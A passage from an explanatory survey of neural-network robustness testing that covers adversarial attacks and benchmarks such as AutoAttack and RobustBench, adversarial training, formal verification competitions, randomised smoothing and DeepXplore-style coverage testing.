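| With CIFS | 80.62% | 57.34% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A tester who used only PGD would conclude that CAS and CIFS help, but under AutoAttack both make the network slightly worse. A3 still helps, but its gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 3. A weak test can therefore rank defences wrongly, even if the tester uses it on every network.

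Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's designers applied it to more than 50 published models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, often by more than ten points. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. A later attack, Margin Decomposition, did better on 16 of 20 defended models, according to the same review. Fixed sets of attacks also overstate the robustness of language-model safeguards.

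### What RobustBench admits and what it shows

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, together with any lower figure that another attack has produced. Because a fixed suite works badly on some kinds of defence, Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general, since gradient-based attacks would fail and the gradient-free ones are weaker.
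- The network must give the same output every time it receives the same input. With a randomised network, the label may vary between runs, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- The network must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

The leaderboard's creators accept that its rules, which exclude some defences, may bias the ranking, but they judged a trustworthy ranking more important than a complete one. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appear. The software also flags results that look unreliable, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks.

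On 2 April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The attack budget was 8/255 in the L∞ norm, so an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ImageNet budget is 4/255. The best ImageNet model in the collection that Croce and colleagues offered for download in May 2026 had a robust accuracy of 59.68% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.62%. That collection leaves out a few models on the full leaderboard.

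An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 0% on the same test. Four proposed defences with accuracies around 90% on unaltered images score below 1.4%. The network of Mądry and colleagues has held up much better. It scored 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD in their 2017 paper, and the leaderboard's version still scores 44.04%.

Adaptive attacks have changed the ranking at the top of the table. An add-on called MeanSparse, fitted to the leading network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack using BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the score of the network without the add-on. Another entry, which treats part of the network as a physical system that settles into a stable state, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the testers added examples made on a related network. I trust the broad ranking more than gaps of one or two points, especially for new kinds of defence that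 few people have tried to break.

The rules also exclude some high scores. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, using a network of coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a shared rhythm. Because the network starts each run from a random state, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They also tried gradient-free attacks, transferred examples and stronger settings to look for masking. These checks are sensible, but randomised defences have a poor record, and 76.63% is not directly comparable with 73.71% because the protocols differ.

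### Adversarial training

Most of the networks near the top of RobustBench owe their robustness to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues expressed as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: find the change δ that raises the loss most. The minimum outside is the trainer's: choose weights θ that keep even this worst loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training alternates between the two:

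1. Take a batch of training images and run a few steps of PGD on each one.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then repeat with the next batch.

The network changes in each round of adversarial training, so the attacker has to start again. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this repeated attack as the reason the method is hard to scale up.

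Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the collection that Croce and colleagues distribute, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and none under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies 34.96% under attack but only 64.02% of unaltered photographs. According to the features account from the previous section, this happens because the network learns to ignore non-robust features, which would have helped it on unaltered images.

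Trainers can adjust the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. TRADES uses one loss term for accuracy on the original image and another, weighted by β, for how much the prediction changes under attack, so a higher β favours robustness. Another approach combines an ordinary network with a robust one. One such combination, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the leading network, its ordinary accuracy is 1.5 points higher and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

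A network that is robust to attacks is not necessarily robust to bad weather. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions they used, which include noise and blur.

### How far more computing power can go

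The leading CIFAR-10 network came from a study of how robustness grows with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic data it reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found by fitting (this β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES). More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become.

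The formula showed that earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. The previous record-holder had 267 million weights. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computing budget, scored about one point higher. A larger training run produced the 73.71% record.

Bartoldson and colleagues projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

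To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three of them and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like the wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

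If people classified the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the projected plateau. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the benchmark that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The agreement between the two figures of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau is extrapolated across about nine orders of magnitude of computing power. The human figure comes from three raters on the research team, who also made mistakes on the unattacked versions of these small, blurry photographs. The attacks targeted the network, so the human figure does not measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. The finding that some benchmark images no longer match their labels is much firmer, since anyone can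 check it by looking at the images.

But invalid images explain only part of the gap, because 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors were on images that passed the validity test. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that even the most robust networks they tested confidently assigned vast numbers of images to classes where people would not put them. They saw some resemblance to human perception only in the classes where these images varied in the fewest directions.

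In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the picture. A tenfold increase in training data went with a 3.2-point fall in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point fall. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these trends do not cleanly separate the two causes. Six people classified more than 93% of the patterned images correctly at every difficulty level, so models still have plenty of room to improve before they match people on this test, unlike on the CIFAR-10 one.

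For text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used language models of different sizes as spam filters and measured how much adversarial training each needed before a strong attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation required grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times larger would thus need about four times as much computation for adversarial training, but ten times as much for its original training. This is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 projection, although the target is easier than human-level performance. When trained instead against a weaker attack that tries random words, no model met the target.

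### Automating the attacker

If each new defence needs its own adaptive attack, the number of skilled attackers limits how many defences can be tested. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents could write these attacks. An agent receives a paper describing a defence and the code that implements it, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. The score is the defended network's accuracy on those images, so no human judge is needed.

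Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 research papers and used automatic filters and manual checks to find 211 diverse defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 from a Google course on testing robustness. The course versions are rewrites of defences from the literature, made simple and easy to analyse.

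In the final version, published at the ICML conference in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones. The difference probably has more to do with the code than with the defences. Research code is often poorly documented and depends on outdated software, so an agent has to understand how it works before attacking it. Success on the course defences was also a poor predictor of success on the real ones. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the course defences and 13% of the real ones, while the newer Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

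Some of the real defences already had published attacks, which a model might have seen in training. But in the earlier experiments, giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. A successful attack also does not prove that the original defence is worthless, since the benchmark may use a simplified version or poor settings. All these figures come from models available by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what later agents can do.

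Other tools automate the routine parts of a test. Libraries such as Foolbox and CleverHans supply ready-made attacks, but the tester must choose among them. Talluri's AUTO-ART combines more than 50 attacks with a quick screening stage that checks for masked gradients and estimates robustness from how well the network separates classes internally. The estimate is about 30 times faster than running an attack. Its ranking of networks agreed with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so up to about one pair in ten came out in the opposite order. That is accurate enough to decide which networks to test first, but not to compare networks of similar robustness. The estimation method has been validated only on convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers that now lead on ImageNet.

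AUTO-ART also tests each network under several norms and reports the worst result. On leading CIFAR-10 models, the worst case was 23.5 points below the average. An earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. A network's rank on a leaderboard for one norm and one budget therefore indicates little about how well it will resist an attacker who can choose a different norm or budget.

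## Proving that no adversarial example exists

An attack that fails leaves open the chance that a better one would succeed. Formal verification tries to remove that doubt by reasoning about every allowed input at once. Take a classifier that gives each class k a score s(k), an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation budget ε. The verifier has to prove that

s(y) − s(k) > 0 at every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for every class k other than y

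This difference is called the margin. If its smallest value over the whole set is above zero, the set contains no adversarial example. An input where the margin is zero or less is a counterexample.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs PGD for a minute and declares the network robust if the attack fails always gives an answer, but it is unsound.

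Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a sound verifier proves that no adversarial example exists. It is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5 in the original image, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Both then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes

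h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), margin = h₂ − 4.5h₁

The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₂. Combining the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁ gives a margin of at least 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

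No input produces −0.1, because h₂ cannot be 0.8 while h₁ is 0.2. For h₂ to be 0.8, both inputs must be 0.4, and then h₁ is 0. For h₁ to be 0.2, x₁ must be 0.6 and x₂ must be 0.4, and then h₂ is 1. Interval bounds allow the impossible combination because they treat the two units as independent.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores it:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8.
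- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is −3.5x₁ + 5.5x₂. Its minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so the margin never drops below 0.1 and the network is robust on this set. In each case the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to minimise. The unit h₂ needs no split because x₁ + x₂ is always positive here.

### Exact methods and why they can be slow

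If n ReLUs in a network can each be either active or inactive, there are up to 2ⁿ cases to check. Exact methods try to determine whether an adversarial example exists without checking them all. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the rule that a ReLU with input z must output h = max(0, z). It then repairs the ReLUs that break this rule, one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

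Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For h₁, with z = x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 0.2a, h₁ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force h₁ to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force h₁ to equal z. The optimiser minimises the margin over x₁, x₂ and a, and the minimum is 0.1.

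Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A 3-SAT problem can be encoded as a network by turning each clause into a unit. For example, "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further units reject inputs other than 0 and 1. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so an efficient verifier for every ReLU network would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

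Some networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, has been a standard test since Reluplex. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a verifier could in principle face up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

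### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Much of that speed comes from replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h₁ this gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting it into the margin gives

margin ≥ −1.25x₁ + 3.25x₂ − 0.45

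which is at least 0.1 on the allowed set. The relaxation proves robustness without a split, because the line keeps the connection between h₁ and the inputs. It loses nothing here because the worst input lies at an end point, where the line meets the ReLU.

This method fails on a slightly larger network. If we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and also subtract 4.5h₃ from the margin, the lines allow h₁ + h₃ to be as large as 0.2 for every input, so the bound is again 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. But h₁ and h₃ can't both be positive. If we split the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂, one of these units is zero and the other is linear on each side, and the minimum margin is 0.1 on both sides.

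Branch-and-bound repeats this process:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with the relaxation.
2. If the bound is positive, that part of the problem is finished.
3. Otherwise, split a ReLU or cut the input range in two, and return to step 1 for each part.
4. Stop when no parts remain or a counterexample turns up.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, runs this search on graphics processors and is named after two sets of numbers it tunes. Where the margin rises with h, the tool needs a line below the ReLU, and h ≥ αz is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. It adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound.

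The β values account for the split conditions. In the branch where x₁ ≤ x₂, for example, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so if β is zero or more, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin can't raise it. The minimum of the new expression over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin in that branch. With a well-chosen β, it can be tighter than a bound that ignores the split.

### What the tools can prove

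VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verification tools on computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores so that every benchmark counts equally.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The other seven faced 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, which fewer entrants had voted to include. The table combines the 2025 regular-track results, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), with those for 2026, when there were 24 regular benchmarks and 13 tools. "Wrong" includes cases where the counterexample was missing or the organisers could not confirm it.

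| Tool | Score, 2025 | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 95.4% | 0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 90.3% | 5 | 78.2% | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 77.5% | 0 | 79.4% | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69.4% | 2 | 52.7% | 1 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 40.8% | 0 | 59.0% | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59.1% | 0 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53.3% | 55 | 16.6% | 2 |
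| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | – | 92.1% | 0 |

Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that Huan Zhang's team, which develops α,β-CROWN, had won the annual verification competition four years in a row by 2024. The team won again in 2025 and 2026. However, it proposed 4 of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, and entrants can tune their tools to each benchmark, so an ordinary user might see a smaller lead.

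Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, ahead of tools that had been in development for years. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

The overall share of problems solved overstates the tools' ability, because 1,080 of the 2,699 regular problems in 2025 concerned text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 92.3% of the rest. It solved 64.5% of the problems on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify small photographs into 100 classes. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest images from those problems.

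A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The 2025 networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the largest, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved 62.5% of the problems.

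### Certified accuracy

Some training methods aim to make a network easy to verify as well as robust. Adversarial training uses the loss on an attacked image, which may miss the worst case. Certified training also uses a loss computed from bounds, such as the interval bounds above, so the network learns weights for which the bounds stay tight. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

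| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

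Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art, but a proof of this kind currently means giving up a lot of accuracy. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is less than half of the 73.71% that the RobustBench leader scores under attack, and ordinary accuracy is also far lower.

Timeouts can also distort comparisons between networks. At 2/255, the standard network appears more robust than the wide one by almost six points. But if every image that timed out is robust, the wide network is more robust, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%. The apparent ranking may therefore be due to the verifier's time limit rather than the networks themselves.

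### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks than branch-and-bound does, because it uses only the network's predictions and doesn't have to analyse every layer. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 version builds a new classifier, g, from an existing one, f. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common prediction.

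Let p be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the answer of g can't change within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

as *RRISE* (2026) sets out. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

When an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, f's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, and the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.91 at worst. It can't fall to one half, where another class could tie, until the move reaches 1.16. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but the extra noise makes images harder to classify, which lowers p.

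Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate is statistical. The usual procedure counts votes and replaces p with a lower confidence bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.976, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to about 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is just over 1.14. *RRISE* reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU hours, and instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares.

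The certificate applies only to g, so it does not protect a system that deploys f alone. Running g means running f many times on each input and taking a vote. With too few votes, the deployed version may give a different answer from the ideal g in the theorem.

An L2 radius also translates poorly into a limit per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.74, which is outside the radius in the example. That radius covers a change to every value of about 5/255 in a CIFAR-10 image, and less than 1/255 in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

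Published certified accuracies therefore mean little unless the norm is given. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 83.8% on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0, measured on a small Jetson Orin Nano computer. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A radius of 3.0 lets an attacker turn three colour values from their minimum to their maximum, which a limit of 8/255 per value forbids. But changing every value by 8/255 adds up to about 96, far more than 3.0. The 75.7% reported here and the 35.49% in the table above measure resistance to different attacks.

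### Whether a verified network is safe

A certificate covers one property on one set of inputs. It does not limit how much the network reveals about its training data, as differential privacy is meant to do, or how long the network takes to run. Even against adversarial examples, a proof can fail to make the network safe in several ways.

A proof may cover the wrong set of inputs. The stop sign with stickers from the earlier section lies outside any small per-pixel budget, so a certificate for such a budget would not have covered it. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99% of its problems in 2026, but its tolerances are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is too small a movement to matter to most robots.

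In another benchmark, the verifier checks boxes of numbers that stand for paraphrases of a sentence. Such a box may include points that match no sentence and leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. The set of allowed changes can also be large enough to change the correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within 8/255 made some images look like a different class. If a network is certified to keep its correct answer for the original image under these changes, it is guaranteed to misclassify the altered image.

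Daggitt (2025) divides the safety argument for a system that contains a network into three proofs. The first shows that the system is safe in its environment if the component built around the network meets some condition on real-world quantities. The second shows that the component meets this condition if the network meets a condition on its numerical inputs and outputs. The third shows that the network meets its condition, and it is the only one of the three that a verifier supplies.

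The problem is smaller when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state a meaningful property directly. Another benchmark checks safety conditions for simple control systems over their entire range of states. These proofs still depend on an accurate model of how the system moves.

Many proofs also assume exact real numbers, while networks run with rounded ones, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. Rounding errors of around one ten-millionth are far too small to invalidate a proof with a margin of 0.1, as in the worked example, but they may invalidate one with a margin close to zero.

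Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer and failed on another, so they scored the 2025 competition twice, once exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth. On the benchmark with 100 classes of photographs, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their results conflicted on at least 19. NNV won that benchmark under exact scoring, but when the error was allowed, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

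The 2026 rules specify which software replays each counterexample. A counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the replay uses rounded arithmetic, so the rule makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't establish which answer is right. A verifier can instead allow for rounding in its own bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

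Verifiers can have bugs. To look for them, α,β-CROWN's team built SoundnessBench, a set of problems with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. All 50 problems in the 2025 set had a counterexample, but NeuralSAT reported proofs that none existed for 12 of them, and CORA did so for 18. The exact scoring gave both tools points for these false proofs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but in 2026 it received its only penalty on a new version of the benchmark.

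The counts of wrong verdicts need careful reading because they combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples. A false proof is more dangerous, since it can lead people to use an unsafe network. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong verdicts in 2026, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT's count rose from 5 in 2025 to 94 in 2026, and 86 of the 94 were on a benchmark where it had none the year before. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the stricter check on counterexamples probably explains much of the rise.

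False proofs are also harder to catch. In 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. But the benchmark's designers had removed images for which a strong attack could find an adversarial example, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be genuine, but the competition had no way to check them.

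Smoothing avoids search-tree errors because it doesn't use a search tree, but its theorems can still contain mistakes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examined AuditVotes, a method that discards some noisy copies of an input before counting votes. The stated radius uses each class's share of the remaining copies, while the proof uses the probability that a copy both remains and receives that class's label. These quantities differ whenever the filter discards any copies, so the proof doesn't establish the stated radius without a further argument.

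One way to guard against verifier bugs is to have the verifier output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the worked example, the proof would list the split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and the bounds 0.8 and 0.1. The checker would confirm that the two cases cover every input and recompute both minima. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or whether the verifier's code has bugs.

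VNN-COMP doesn't yet require verifiers to produce checkable proofs, though its 2025 and 2026 reports list them as a longer-term goal. These proofs can be very large because they need an entry for each case the search could not avoid. General theorem provers, which mathematicians use to check proofs by computer, also have trouble with networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters may crash the prover. A checker would remove most of the need to trust the verifier, but it would confirm only the stated property for the supplied network file.

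## Coverage, fuzzing and mutation testing

Attacks and certificates usually deal with a small neighbourhood around one input, so they do not show whether the tests have exercised the rest of the network. For ordinary software, programmers check this with code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. Tests cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs, so low coverage is a sign that the tests are incomplete.

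Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because almost every input runs the same lines of code and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs ran all of the code in every network, but they never activated more than about a third of a network's neurons above a set threshold, and in one large image classifier they activated only 0.3%. The paper proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines of code.

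### Judging answers without a specification

A tester also needs to know which answers are wrong. Ordinary software often has a written specification, but nobody can write one that defines which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Adversarial attacks avoid the need for one by relying on the assumption that a small enough change to an input does not change its correct label. Two older methods from software testing allow larger changes.

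Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike. If two driving networks steer in opposite directions on the same image, at least one is probably wrong. No one has to label the image, but the disagreement doesn't show which network made the mistake. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share, and the transfer of adversarial examples between networks suggests that shared mistakes are common.

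Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester states a relation that should hold between inputs, for instance that a slightly darker photograph of a road should produce almost the same steering angle, and looks for pairs that break it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two such tools for driving networks. DeepTest applies geometric changes to road images, and DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow. The test is meaningful only if the relation is true, and it isn't true for a photograph darkened until it is black, which has no correct steering angle. The test also misses errors when the network gives the same wrong answer to both images.

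### How DeepXplore works

DeepXplore combines differential testing with a measure called neuron coverage. For a set of test inputs and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input) / (all neurons)

The paper's formula counts a neuron only if it exceeds t on all inputs, but this is evidently a mistake, since the text counts a neuron if at least one input activates it.

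The tool starts from unlabelled inputs, called seeds, that all the networks under test put in the same class c. For each seed it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one network, j, at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no input has activated so far, and compute the gradient, with respect to the input, of

   (the other networks' scores for c, added up) − λ₁ · (network j's score for c) + λ₂ · (output of n)

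3. Adjust the gradient so that the input stays realistic, and move the input a step in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until network j disagrees with the others. Save the input and record which neurons it activated.

The first two terms push network j away from predicting class c while keeping the other networks predicting it. The third steers the input towards activating an unused part of the network. The search resembles PGD, but it limits changes to the input with rules about realism instead of a perturbation budget. It may brighten or darken a whole image, or add black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. It may add entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and components, but may not remove any.

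Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 seeds per run:

| Data | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity driving video | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files, harmless or malicious | Three networks of different depths | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
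| Android apps, harmless or malicious | Three networks of different shapes | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. The paper calls all of these findings erroneous behaviours, though strictly the tool counts disagreements.

These totals don't show how much the coverage term contributed. Pei and colleagues tested this on MNIST by running the search with λ₂ set to 0 and then to 1. In the first of three trials, coverage rose only from 69.4% to 70.6%, and the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Disagreements also fell in the other two trials. They argue that variety matters more than the count, since a tester can inflate the count with tiny variations on one error. As evidence of variety, they report that the average distance between the generated images and their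 seeds rose from 237.9 to 283.3.

I don't find this convincing, because the distance measures how far each image moved from its seed, not how much the generated images differ from each other. The tool could only brighten or darken the images in this experiment, so a greater distance mostly means a bigger change in lighting.

Two other results are more favourable. Pairs of digits from the same class shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for pairs from different classes, so the set of active neurons reflects what is in the image. Retraining the MNIST networks with 100 generated images also improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining with 100 random or adversarial images.

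### Full coverage with an error left in

A small example shows what neuron coverage can miss. Suppose a network takes one number x between 0 and 4 and should answer "yes" whenever x is above 1. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(x − 3), h₄ = ReLU(1 − x)

It answers "yes" if the score h₁ − 3h₂ + 4h₃ − h₄ is above zero. With a threshold of zero, three test inputs give:

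| x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score | Answer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
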